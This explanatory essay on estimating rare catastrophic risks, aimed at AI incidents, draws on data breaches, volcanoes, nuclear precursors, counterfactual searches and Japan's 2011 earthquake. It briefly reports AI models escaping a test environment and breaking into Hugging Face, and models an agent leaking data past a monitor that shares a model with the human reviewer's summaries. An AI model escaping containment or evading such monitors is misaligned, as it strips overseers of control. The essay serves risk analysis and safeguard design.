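With a = 2, an analyst can rank the harm by its recorded average and be nearly right. With a = 1.1, more than half of the expected loss comes from events larger than any in a typical record, and a record with ten times as many events would reduce that share only to 43%. If a is 1 or less, the formula fails because the average loss is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling, but the average then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it.

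Data breaches in Japan illustrate how uneven losses can be. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), companies notified Japan's privacy regulator of 830 cases of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October. Of these, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, and four affected more than 10 million each. The 588 small breaches therefore affected fewer than 59 million people in total, while the four largest affected at least 40 million. A database that omitted only those four would leave out a large part of the harm.

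Nobody has a reliable estimate of the tail exponent for AI harms. To estimate it, an analyst needs losses on a common scale such as dollars or deaths, and most AI incident entries have no such figure. Even a good fit to small losses may not hold for large ones, a problem seismologists also face when extrapolating earthquake sizes. Some harms are also naturally limited in size. A single driverless-car crash can kill only so many people, whereas a fault in software that every car shares could kill far more. The heavy-tail argument is a reason to find out which kind of harm one faces, but it does not by itself show that AI losses are heavy-tailed.

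### When the rate is changing

The calculations so far assume that next year will resemble the past. If the rate of a harm doubles every year, the expected events over five years total 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, and the sixth year alone adds 32. An analyst who used the five-year average would forecast about 6 units for the sixth year, about a fifth of the true figure.

The rule of three also understates the risk if the rate of catastrophes doubles each year. After five years without one, we can still say with 95% confidence that the total expected over those years was no more than 3. But the bound for next year is then 3 × 32/31, or about 3.1 events, compared with 0.6 if the rate were steady. A longer record barely lowers it. After ten years without a catastrophe, the bound is 3 × 1,024/1,023, which is still about 3. If the rate halves each year, the rule overstates the risk instead,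 because the bound after five such years is about 0.05.

A rate can grow because use grows, as with the surge in chatbot users. If the danger per use stays the same, the bound for a coming year is 3 times that year's use divided by all use so far. New abilities are harder to allow for. If a model could not help anyone design a pathogen, years of harmless use are no evidence about a model that can, so the relevant record for that risk starts only when the ability appears. Better safeguards may lower the danger, as they seem to have done for ChatGPT's responses to suicidal users.

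The Japanese figures show how quickly a recent average can become useless. Reports of breaches stayed below 200 a month from April to June. A Jiji Press story, *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026), gives 212 for July, 235 for August and 303 for September, excluding financial and telecommunications firms. At the end of September, an analyst could have forecast the next 16 days in several ways:

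| Method | Forecast for October 1–16 |
|---|---|
| Average of April to September | About 110 |
| September's daily rate | About 160 |
| September's growth continued for another month | About 200 |
| Reports the regulator received | 830 |

Even the forecast that allowed for growth was too low by a factor of four. *Double Trouble* links many of the breaches to AI tools that are good at finding weak points in computer systems, though it gives no count.

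Some of the jump may also come from what the regulator counts. One attack on a cloud provider can expose many of its customers, and each of them may file a report. According to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), another Jiji Press story, an attack on a single service, KARTE, on November 13 affected about 2,200 companies. The private research firm in that story counted 237 breaches in all of November, so it cannot have counted each company separately. Comparing that total with the regulator's 830 for half of October would suggest that breaches had fallen sharply, but the two were counting different things. Clustering also matters for the rule of three, which assumes that events are independent, because a thousand companies that share one provider are much closer to one trial than to a thousand.

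### Events that happened but left no record

*Global recording rates for large eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and Cashman, 2016) estimates how much of the record of large eruptions is missing. It uses a database of eruptions that each threw out at least 100 million tonnes of material. It assumes that the true global rate stayed constant, that the database is complete from 1980, and that earlier periods were never better recorded than later ones. The gap between an earlier period's recorded rate and the modern rate then gives an estimate of how many eruptions are missing. For instance, if the database showed 0.4 eruptions a year in a complete modern period and 0.1 in an earlier century, it would hold about a quarter of that century's eruptions. The paper estimates that the share of eruptions recorded was below 50% before 1600 and below 20% before 1100.

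A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Regional and global under-recording of large explosive eruptions* (2018), estimates that overall about 40% of such eruptions in the past thousand years are missing from the record. The gaps differ by region and have ordinary historical causes. Indonesia's record improves around the time the Dutch East India Company arrived. Iceland has a long written tradition, but many of its early records were lost, some in a shipwreck and others in the Copenhagen fire of 1728.

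These corrections matter most for the largest events. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) counted eruptions of each size only from the date when the record for that size looked complete, and allowed for very large eruptions missing from the record. They also found 163 entries that understated an eruption's size because they used a rounded-down grade instead of a measurement. They estimated a return period of 17,000 years, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years, for super-eruptions, which eject at least a trillion tonnes of material. Earlier estimates of the return period were substantially longer.

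This method assumes that volcanoes erupt at a roughly steady global rate, so a rise in entries must come from better recording. Rougier and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test that assumption with the same data. AI analysts can't simply copy the method, because the true rate of AI incidents is changing as well as the recording. They need at least one nearly complete part of the record, such as compulsory crash reports, to compare the rest against.

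At least one database would almost certainly have recorded a full-scale AI catastrophe in the past five years, but small private harms often go unrecorded. A record that includes dramatic cases but misses mild ones makes large events look more common than they are. Fitting a Pareto distribution to it would give an exponent that is too low and a tail that is too heavy, so an incomplete record can exaggerate extreme losses as well as hide them.

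### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

A disaster that wiped out all observers would leave nobody to record it. For this reason, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic shadow* that people who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes from past frequencies will set it too low. On this view, anyone who looks back will find zero extinctions whether the yearly risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, so the rule of three does not apply.

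Critics reply that survival is evidence too. In one thought experiment, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, yet has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Likewise, people who survive a dangerous period have some evidence that it was less dangerous than it might have been. This reply seems right for AI, because the people looking back at the past five years were alive when those years began and could have died during them. It is less clearly right for disasters in the deep past that could have prevented humans from evolving.

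Other species offer a partial check, because their extinction need not have prevented humans from being here to observe it. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 per year on the risk of extinction from natural causes. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses the fossil record to estimate that a species' average risk of extinction is about 1 in a million per year, well below that bound. It therefore doesn't look as though humans survived a high natural risk by luck. Neither figure measures the risk from dangers that humans have only just created.

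The dispute over observer selection makes little difference for most AI risks. A pandemic that killed millions or a month-long national blackout would leave plenty of people to record it. Observer selection therefore doesn't explain the absence of such events, because it is an argument about extinction.

### Borrowing a longer record

If five years of AI is too short a record, an analyst can use a wider *reference class*, a larger set of similar past cases. Steinhardt did this with wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year, or roughly a 5% chance in 25 years.

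Five centuries with 11 events are much better evidence than five years with none, but the longer record has several of the problems described above. The number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because people kept better records. Catastrophes became much rarer after about 1960. Years may also be the wrong unit. World economic output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous nineteen centuries, and if risk follows growth, a modern decade should contain far more catastrophes than a medieval one. Steinhardt raises this possibility but doubts that the data support it.

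The historical tail is also extremely heavy. Among events that kill more than 1% of humanity, those ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent (a Pareto exponent of 1). Events that kill between 10% and 100% of humanity would then account for as many expected deaths as those that kill between 1% and 10%. The pattern breaks down below 1%, and Steinhardt acknowledges that the true distribution may have a thinner tail.

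For AI, the larger difficulty is deciding which reference class it belongs to. Many technologies have appeared since 1500, and none has directly caused a catastrophe on this scale. If AI is one more technology, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe of 10% per technology for a list of 30 technologies and 1% for a list of 300, and there is no agreed list. Steinhardt also considers a much less comforting class, the arrival of a highly capable new species. While humans were spreading across the world, between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of mammal species died out, compared with an expected 4%. Climate change contributed, but humans were probably the main cause on most continents outside Eurasia.

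Steinhardt argues that AI shares features with past causes of catastrophe because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in large groups. He therefore adds 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe killing 10% of humanity within 25 years. Two-thirds of the resulting 15% is his personal judgment about AI, and only the other third comes from the five centuries of history. The threshold is also far above most of the failures that regulators and insurers worry about. Even 1% of the world's population is about 80 million people, so an insurer cannot use these rates to estimate how often a nationwide payments outage will happen.

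The wider record is more useful for checking other people's estimates. Anyone who puts the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity above 0.2% a year is claiming that AI is more dangerous than wars, famines and epidemics combined have been since 1500. That may be true, but the evidence has to come from what AI systems can do and how people use them.

### Signs that base-rate triage will mislead

An analyst should look beyond recorded frequencies when any of these is true:

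- The risk would deserve money even at a yearly rate far below 3 divided by the number of years observed.
- A handful of entries account for most of the recorded loss.
- Next year's use will be a large share of all use so far, or new models can do things that earlier ones could not.
- One flaw, attack or supplier could produce hundreds of entries at once.
- The count changed at the same time as the reporting rules, the contributors or the press coverage.
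- The event would destroy the records or kill the people who keep them.
- Two reasonable priors, or two reasonable reference classes, put the risk at opposite ends of the ranking.

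## Learning about large failures from small ones and near misses

Even when no catastrophe has occurred, analysts can learn from smaller events, including *near misses*, which caused little or no harm but could have caused much more if some detail had been different. Safety managers in mines, refineries and power plants have recorded such events for decades, with mixed results. A fall in minor incidents sometimes means that a disaster has become less likely, but not always.

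### Heinrich's pyramid

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich analyzed about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. The numbers form a pyramid when drawn as layers. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) describes how the pyramid also became a theory of what causes incidents. If small and large incidents have the same causes, a manager who removes the causes of the small ones will prevent the large ones too.

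Heinrich's ratio is hard to defend. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, his original files no longer exist, and he changed the numbers in later editions of his book without explaining why. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) treats his causal theory as a myth of the safety profession, since many deaths and severe injuries happen without any warning from smaller incidents. Some studies comparing the causes of minor and major incidents have found shared causes, while others have found distinct ones.

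A hypothetical factory shows how the theory can fail. It has 300 minor incidents a year, of which 290 are slips and cuts and 10 are small gas leaks. Better floors and gloves halve the slips and cuts, so the total falls by 48%, from 300 to 155. The factory still has 10 leaks a year, so it is as likely to explode as before.

The best evidence for the pyramid comes from Yorio and Moore themselves, who followed more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They found that a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. More severe incidents were stronger predictors, although this pattern depended on how the researchers divided incidents by severity.

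That finding doesn't prove that preventing the small incidents would have prevented the deaths, because a badly run mine may produce both. The kind of incident also matters. American mines must report certain events even if nobody is hurt, including roof falls, gas explosions and any entrapment of a worker for 30 minutes or more. All of these can kill miners, so the data already left out many mishaps that could never have killed anyone. This fits the advice of the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who recommends concentrating on the incidents that could have become major ones. Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle* reports that Hale rejects the idea that minor and major incidents share causes.

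### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent inquiry, and BP appointed a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of the company's American refineries.

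Before the explosion, BP had greatly reduced its rate of personal injuries. The panel accepted that this improvement was real but found that BP had mistaken it for a sign of good *process safety*, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. Process safety means keeping flammable and toxic materials under control. Injury rates mostly reflect slips, trips and falls, and preventing those does not stop a vessel from overflowing. CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* therefore called on BP's executives to improve incident reporting and adopt new indicators of safety.

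An AI regulator could make BP's mistake with the incident record. Suppose courts report fewer fabricated citations because chatbots have become more accurate. That would help courts, but it wouldn't show whether a developer could stop a thief from copying a model's weights.

### Accident precursors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs a precursor program that estimates how close each minor event came to damaging a reactor's core. Analysts use a model of the plant that lists the defenses that would have to fail before the core was damaged, and the chance that each one fails when needed. They mark the equipment that failed in the real event as failed, leave the rest at its usual failure rates, and calculate the probability that the remaining defenses would have failed too. This probability is called the *conditional core damage probability*.

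Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the power grid. The plant has two diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing, and a last backup with a 5% chance. If the failures are independent, the conditional probability of losing all power, given the storm, is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 2 in 100,000. If one generator was already broken when the storm hit, the probability is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. If the plant kept power both times, a log of storms would list two identical events with no damage, even though the plant was fifty times as likely to lose all power in the second.

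The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024. The NRC screened out 141 as minor and analyzed the other 24, nine of which proved to be precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. Out-of-order equipment counts as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least 1 in a million. The threshold for sudden events such as a reactor shutdown can be higher, depending on the plant.

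A dramatic event can score lower than a less dramatic one. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and took 41 minutes to put out. The NRC calculated a conditional probability of 6 in a million, which was below that plant's threshold for a precursor. A year earlier a backup generator had failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. No accident followed, but the NRC counted the failure as a precursor because it put the added risk to one of the two reactors at 10 in a million.

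Counting precursors would also not have shown where most of the risk was. The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. In both, the plant had lost its outside power supply. Eliminating the other 72 would have reduced the count by 97% but the risk by only about a third.

Precursors can support a much more precise estimate than a record of zero catastrophes. Suppose the conditional probabilities of core damage for a decade's precursors add up to 0.0005. The estimated rate is then 0.00005 core-damage accidents a year, while the rule of three, applied to the same ten years without an accident, shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3 a year. The extra precision comes from the plant models and from years of testing pumps and generators. If the models omit a way for the core to fail, the estimate will be too low, and the precursor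 reports may not reveal the omission.

### Do the small and large events share a path?

Both Texas City and the precursor program suggest a test for any minor event. The analyst lists the steps that would lead to a major loss and checks which of them occurred. If none did, a count of such events is no evidence about the major loss, even if a database puts minor events and major losses under the same heading. If some did, the analyst asks what prevented the next step and how often that safeguard fails.

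In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which took them several steps along a path to a serious loss of control. Fixing the weaknesses that let them out could make a worse escape less likely. A self-driving bus that scrapes a wall doesn't bring a national blackout any closer, but it may be a step toward a large road accident if every bus in the fleet runs the software that misjudged the wall. The tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behavior under investigation by September 2026 probably include some that were steps toward a large failure and some that weren't. Their number is a poor measure of the danger until someone works out how many safeguards were left in each case.

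### Searching for worse outcomes

The precursor method starts from a known disaster, core damage. An analyst who doesn't yet know what the disaster would look like can work forward from real events, imagining how each could have turned out worse. Each reimagined event is called a *downward counterfactual*. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (Woo, 2019) sets out a procedure for doing this. Woo works at Risk Management Solutions, which builds catastrophe models for insurers.

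The analyst takes a notable event and looks for a change that would have made the loss somewhat larger, perhaps by 10%. The analyst then adds further changes, each making the loss larger still, until nobody can think of another plausible one. Woo recommends doing this in a group, with each person proposing a change in turn, because some people are better at imagining disasters than others. Common changes are to the event's time and place, the energy it released, and the decisions people made.

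Woo's best-known example starts with a plane crash and reaches the attacks of September 11, 2001, in four steps:

1. On October 31, 1999, EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic after leaving New York, killing everyone on board. In Woo's account a pilot did this deliberately.
2. The plane could have come down near the coast and also killed people on boats.
3. It could have crashed soon after takeoff in Queens, a borough of New York, and killed people on the ground. Another airliner did crash there in November 2001, because its rudder failed.
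4. The pilot could have turned back and flown into a Manhattan skyscraper. Terrorists had already planned something similar in December 1994, when they hijacked an Air France plane and meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower.

According to one of his aides, Osama bin Laden had the same idea when he heard about the EgyptAir crash. The search finds the most important feature of the 2001 attacks, the use of an airliner as a weapon, but it ends with one suicidal pilot and one building, whereas the real attackers hijacked four planes. The second and third steps only change where the plane crashes, while the fourth gives the pilot a new aim, and most of the doubt about the scenario is about that step.

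On July 7, 2017, Air Canada flight 759 was about to land at San Francisco, but the pilot had lined up with a taxiway where four full planes were waiting to take off. Lloyd's *Reimagining history* (2017), a report from the London insurance market, says the jet was 30 meters above the ground when it abandoned the landing. Had it continued for five more seconds, it would have hit the third plane in line. More than 500 passengers were at risk in what could have been the worst accident in aviation history, but an insurer's record of losses would not include this near miss.

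### Weighting the branches

A worse outcome matters for a ranking only if it had a reasonable chance of happening. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, Woo (2017) therefore has the analyst list the other losses each event could have caused and give each a probability. The event's expected loss may be quite different from its actual loss.

The 2015 earthquake in Nepal killed about 9,000 people. It struck around noon on a Saturday, when schools were closed, and wrecked roughly 26,000 empty classrooms. Woo puts the chance of such an earthquake happening during lessons at about 20%, and thinks more than 25,000 people might then have died. If these were the only two cases, the expected toll would be 0.8 × 9,000 + 0.2 × 25,000 = 12,200, about a third more than the actual toll. An earthquake at night, with most people indoors, would be a third, worse case.

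The probabilities are easiest to defend when they come from evidence other than the account of the event itself. An earthquake can strike at any hour, so the 20% comes from a school timetable. In September 2004, before Hurricane Ivan turned away from New Orleans, forecasters at one stage gave it a 25% chance of hitting the city. Hurricane Katrina devastated New Orleans a year later. For the Air Canada jet, the probability could come from the timing of other aborted landings. If 2% of crews in that position pulled up at least five seconds later, the event would represent 0.02 × 500 = 10 expected deaths. The 2% is invented, but an aviation authority could look for the real figure.

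Other probabilities are little more than opinions. Woo gives at least a 10% chance that the informant who exposed the 1994 hijackers' plan would not have done so, and gives no probabilities for the four steps from EgyptAir to September 11.

An average annual loss calculated from the results will be too high unless the analyst also considers how each event could have gone better. Some recorded disasters happened only through bad luck and could easily have been near misses.

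### The HAWK signature scheme

HAWK was a proposed *digital signature* scheme, a way for a computer to check that a message or website comes from its supposed sender. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signatures now in use. In May 2026 it was one of nine candidates left in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

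Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a much faster attack on HAWK. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack reduced the expected work for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Human experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the weakness. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in July. The designers withdrew the scheme, which nobody had deployed, so there was no loss to record.

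The OECD's monitor listed the discovery as a hazard. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) justifies this with an AI-written explanation that future quantum computers and AI could together break Bitcoin's cryptography. That explanation describes the wrong route to harm, because the attack on HAWK needs no quantum computer and Bitcoin doesn't use HAWK. Like the monitor's entry on extinction, this one includes no probability.

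The first step in a downward search is to suppose that the weakness was found later. NIST expected the third round to last about two years, so HAWK could have become a standard later in the decade. If someone had found the weakness after that, companies would have had to replace HAWK in their products. The forum post *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* points out that this is slow and sometimes means replacing equipment. The loss at this step is mainly money and effort.

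The next step is to suppose that someone else had found the weakness. A criminal group or a government might have kept it secret, and everyone else would have continued to trust the signatures. The attack makes HAWK weaker than its designers believed, but HAWK with larger keys is still impractical to break. For forged signatures to cause widespread harm, the secret finder would need a better attack or a target that used small keys.

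A third step would be to suppose that the weakness were in a scheme that already protects banks and websites. That would be far worse, but it is a different event, and the HAWK case is only indirect evidence that it could happen. The case shows that an AI system can find a serious flaw that experts missed, but not that the schemes in use have such flaws. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, argues that too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind these schemes for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

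The evidence about the weights is mixed. The attack combined known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, according to the same post, so other researchers might well have found it before HAWK became a standard. They also knew where to look, since a NIST statement quoted in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* had named HAWK's relatively new security assumptions as a main challenge. But the same facts make it more likely that an attacker with a comparable model would have found it, and $100,000 is not much for a government or a large criminal group. In July 2026 Anthropic had not released its strongest model, which limited who could try, but that protection weakens as other developers catch up.

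*Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026), a post for the security company Entrust, calls the case encouraging because the evaluation process worked as intended. This is partly right, as NIST publishes its candidates so that outsiders can attack them. But Anthropic was free to decide whether to attack HAWK and whether to tell its designers. A regulator who wants to know how safe the process is should ask how often someone with a strong model examines a candidate before it becomes a standard.

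### Objections to counterfactual searches

Critics can fairly say that Woo's search benefits from hindsight. The September 11 attacks and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, another of Woo's main examples, had already happened, so Woo knew which outcome each search had to reach. Woo replies that the information was available beforehand. In 1999 researchers published evidence that an earthquake off Sumatra in 1833 had been about as strong as the one that caused the 2004 tsunami. Most of the earlier wave's energy had gone into the open ocean, but a source farther north would have sent it toward India and Sri Lanka.

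This shows that a search in 1999 could have found the tsunami, but not that anyone would have picked it out from the other scenarios such a search produces. Judging the method would require knowing how many scenarios there were and how many came true. The nearest thing to an advance test comes from Turkey. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* reports that in 2018 Woo and a colleague described how several segments of one major Turkish fault could rupture together. In February 2023 this happened on a different Turkish fault, and tens of thousands of people died. The researchers had described the mechanism correctly but on another fault, so their work would have been useful for writing national building rules but less useful for choosing which city to strengthen first.

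A second difficulty is that the search has no clear stopping point. Starting from real events helps, but the search ends only when no plausible step remains, and people disagree about what is plausible. With enough steps, an analyst can get from a bus scraping a wall to the end of civilization. Requiring a probability for every step shows how unlikely such a chain is, since five steps with a 10% chance each have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. Analysts should also say what supports each step, such as a precedent or a measured failure rate, and mark the steps that have no support. Without these rules, the search could easily produce disasters like the invented Risk C.

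The most serious objection is that near misses give no probability without a model of what would have happened next. NASA had plenty of data about foam breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank. Lloyd's notes that foam came off on more than 80% of the missions with usable images, and that the loss was serious in almost 10%. But NASA didn't know the chance that a serious loss would cause fatal damage. Without that number, a long run of safe landings could be mistaken for evidence that foam was harmless, until foam damage destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003. NRC analysts can calculate the equivalent number for a reactor because they know how its defenses fit together. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system's escape would turn into a national emergency, so for now AI near misses are more useful for finding weak safeguards than for estimating annual rates.

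### What AI developers would have to log

Developers could still measure the part of the path that lies inside their own systems. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from an automated decision into three factors:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × average size of the harm

Near misses are most informative about the middle factor. Srivastava and Sah connect this factor to things a developer can measure, such as how quickly people notice a failure and whether they can override the system before it acts.

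Their main example lacks such measurements. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a 90% chance that a failure would lead to harm and a maximum loss of $500 million. From these assumptions and the actual loss, they infer a 98% chance of failure. But the size of a single loss doesn't show how likely the failure was, because the same failure would have cost Knight $440 million even if its probability had been 1%.

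A useful near-miss log for AI systems would record at least the following:

- what the system did or tried to do, and which permissions and credentials it had;
- which safeguards failed, which one finally stopped it, and which were still in reserve;
- whether a safeguard stopped it by design or somebody happened to notice;
- how long it ran before anyone detected it, and how long it then took to stop;
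- the model version, and whether the event happened in a test or in ordinary use;
- how many tasks of the same kind the system carried out, so that analysts can calculate a rate;
- how often each safeguard fails in deliberate tests, including tests of several at once.

The last item matters because AI safeguards may not fail independently. Suppose an agent tries to send confidential data to a stranger and gets past an automated monitor. If a network filter misses 5% of such attempts and a human reviewer misses 20%, the chance of a leak is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. But if the reviewer relies on a summary from the same model that runs the monitor, the reviewer might miss 80%, and the chance rises to 4%. With 100 such events a year, the developer should expect four leaks instead of one.

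Developers wouldn't need to analyze every event in this detail. The NRC screens out about 85% of its reports first, and an AI developer with thousands of minor episodes could automate much of the sorting. Sharing the results would be harder. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* offers a public database of every precursor since the program began, but California will keep its individual AI incident reports confidential. A developer that carefully logged and published its near misses would also seem more dangerous than a competitor that didn't look for any. Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by requiring the same log from every developer and by judging developers on how their safeguards perform, without giving credit for a low number of entries.

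## How seismologists estimate earthquakes larger than any on record

Seismologists need yearly rates for earthquakes, even those larger than any on record, to inform building codes and sea wall design. Near misses rarely provide these rates, but seismologists have several ways to estimate them. Japan's official forecast for its northeastern coast, the Tohoku region, made little use of these methods and relied mainly on the record of past earthquakes.

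On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku sent a tsunami over 10-meter sea walls. More than 19,000 people died or went missing, and damage reached at least $200 billion. Kamaishi had a $1.6 billion breakwater, yet 935 people died there. According to *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012), many of them could have left in time but thought they were safe.

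### What Japan's hazard map left out

The earthquake began at the Japan Trench, a *subduction zone*, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. A government committee of leading seismologists had divided the trench into six segments. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar, 2011), an article for the catastrophe-modeling firm AIR, reports that the committee set maximum magnitudes of 8 to 8.3 in the north and below 7.5 in the south. The committee assumed that neighboring segments would break separately, except for one pair of zones with evidence of joint ruptures, but five segments broke together in 2011.

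The committee estimated a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years off Miyagi, the part of the coast nearest the rupture's starting point. The 2011 earthquake released about 150 times as much energy as the expected one. On the 2010 hazard map, the area had less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of shaking strong enough to damage well-built structures. That implies a return period of at least 30,000 years (30 ÷ 0.001), but the shaking occurred within two years.

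The mistake was easier to make because the records were good. Seismologists believe that Japan's list of significant earthquakes is complete since 1600, and most segments of the trench had broken more than twice in that time. The committee gave five of the six segments return periods of 134 years or less, so 400 years of data looked ample. It was ample for earthquakes on single segments, but not for a magnitude 9. With none in 411 years, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of 3 ÷ 411 per year, or about one every 137 years. If the true return period was 500 years, the chance of seeing none between 1600 and early 2011 was still 44%.

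A theory also seemed to explain why no magnitude 9 earthquake had been recorded off Tohoku. In 1980 a comparison of the world's trenches found earthquakes that large only where young crust was sinking quickly, and the plate off Tohoku is among the oldest in the world. Then, in 2004, a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the maximum under the theory was about 8. The pattern disappeared when newer data were included. Stein and colleagues explain that the pattern had appeared because the record was short. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and seismologists have been able to measure them reliably only since about 1950. The committee had not yet updated its map to reflect this.

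The committee also had a practical difficulty, because its model required the average time between five-segment ruptures and the time since the last one, and nobody knew either figure. Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar point out that any estimate would have been very subjective. But leaving the rupture out gave it a rate of zero, which the record could not justify either.

### Extending the size-frequency line

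The number of earthquakes falls with size in a regular way, which seismologists call the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or larger, a reflects how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. In the 411 years before the 2011 earthquake, the Japan Trench produced 78 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. The law implies 7.8 of magnitude 8 or more and 0.78 of magnitude 9 or more over the same period, so an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more would occur once every 411 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 530 years. This calculation needs only the list of earthquakes that misled the committee, so anyone could have done it before 2011.

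The observed earthquakes do not quite follow the line. There were 21 of magnitude 7.5 or more, close to the expected 25, but only four of magnitude 8 or more, compared with an expected 7.8. If earthquakes are independent, four or fewer would occur about 11% of the time, so the shortfall may be chance, or the largest earthquakes may be rarer at this trench than the line implies.

The list itself is open to doubt. Of the 78 earthquakes, 43 have occurred since 1900, which makes the yearly rate more than three times as high as in the previous three centuries. Either the trench became much more active, or the older records miss many magnitude 7 earthquakes. These choices change the answer considerably:

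| Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more | Slope b | Return period for magnitude 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 78 since 1600 | 1 | 530 years |
| 78 since 1600 | 0.85 | 260 years |
| 78 since 1600 | 1.29, which fits the four of magnitude 8 or more | 2,000 years |
| 43 since 1900 | 1 | 260 years |

The slope of 0.85 comes from *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* (2026), a forecasting study of the same region. In *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts During the Tohoku Sequence*, Kagan and Jackson (2012) instead started from 109 earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more between 1977 and 2010 and estimated 300 to 370 years.

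Extended far enough, the straight line of the Gutenberg-Richter law predicts earthquakes larger than any fault could produce, so seismologists need an upper limit or a point where the line bends downward. *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2026) compared six versions of the law in Southern California and found that very large earthquakes are rarer than the straight line predicts, by a margin that grows with magnitude. That result supports a bend, but it can't establish where the bend falls for earthquakes at an ocean trench.

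Kagan and Jackson describe the bend by a *corner magnitude* C. For large earthquakes of magnitude M, their formula multiplies the number on the straight line by roughly e^(−10^(1.5(M − C))). The largest earthquake near Tohoku between 1977 and 2010 had a magnitude of 7.7, and a standard statistical fit put the corner at 7.8. With that corner, the multiplier for a magnitude 9 earthquake is about e⁻⁶³, so such an earthquake would be practically impossible. After the 2011 earthquake, the same method gave a corner of 10.97.

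A limit fitted to a short local record therefore depends heavily on the largest earthquake recorded so far. The QuakeGPT study caps its simulated earthquakes at magnitude 9.0, the largest now on record for the region. The cap may matter little for tracking current activity, but using it in a map for building codes would repeat the committee's mistake.

### Budgeting the strain

Seismologists can also estimate large earthquakes from the movement of the plates. At the Japan Trench the plates converge by about 8 centimeters a year. Where they are stuck, the rock bends and stores strain until an earthquake releases it. The size of an earthquake depends on its *seismic moment*, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area that breaks and the distance it slips. Replacing the slip with a year of plate motion gives the moment that builds up each year. With a typical stiffness of 40 billion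 pascals and an area about the size of the 2011 rupture, the result is:

40 billion pascals × 500,000 m × 200,000 m × 0.08 m = 3.2 × 10²⁰ newton-meters a year

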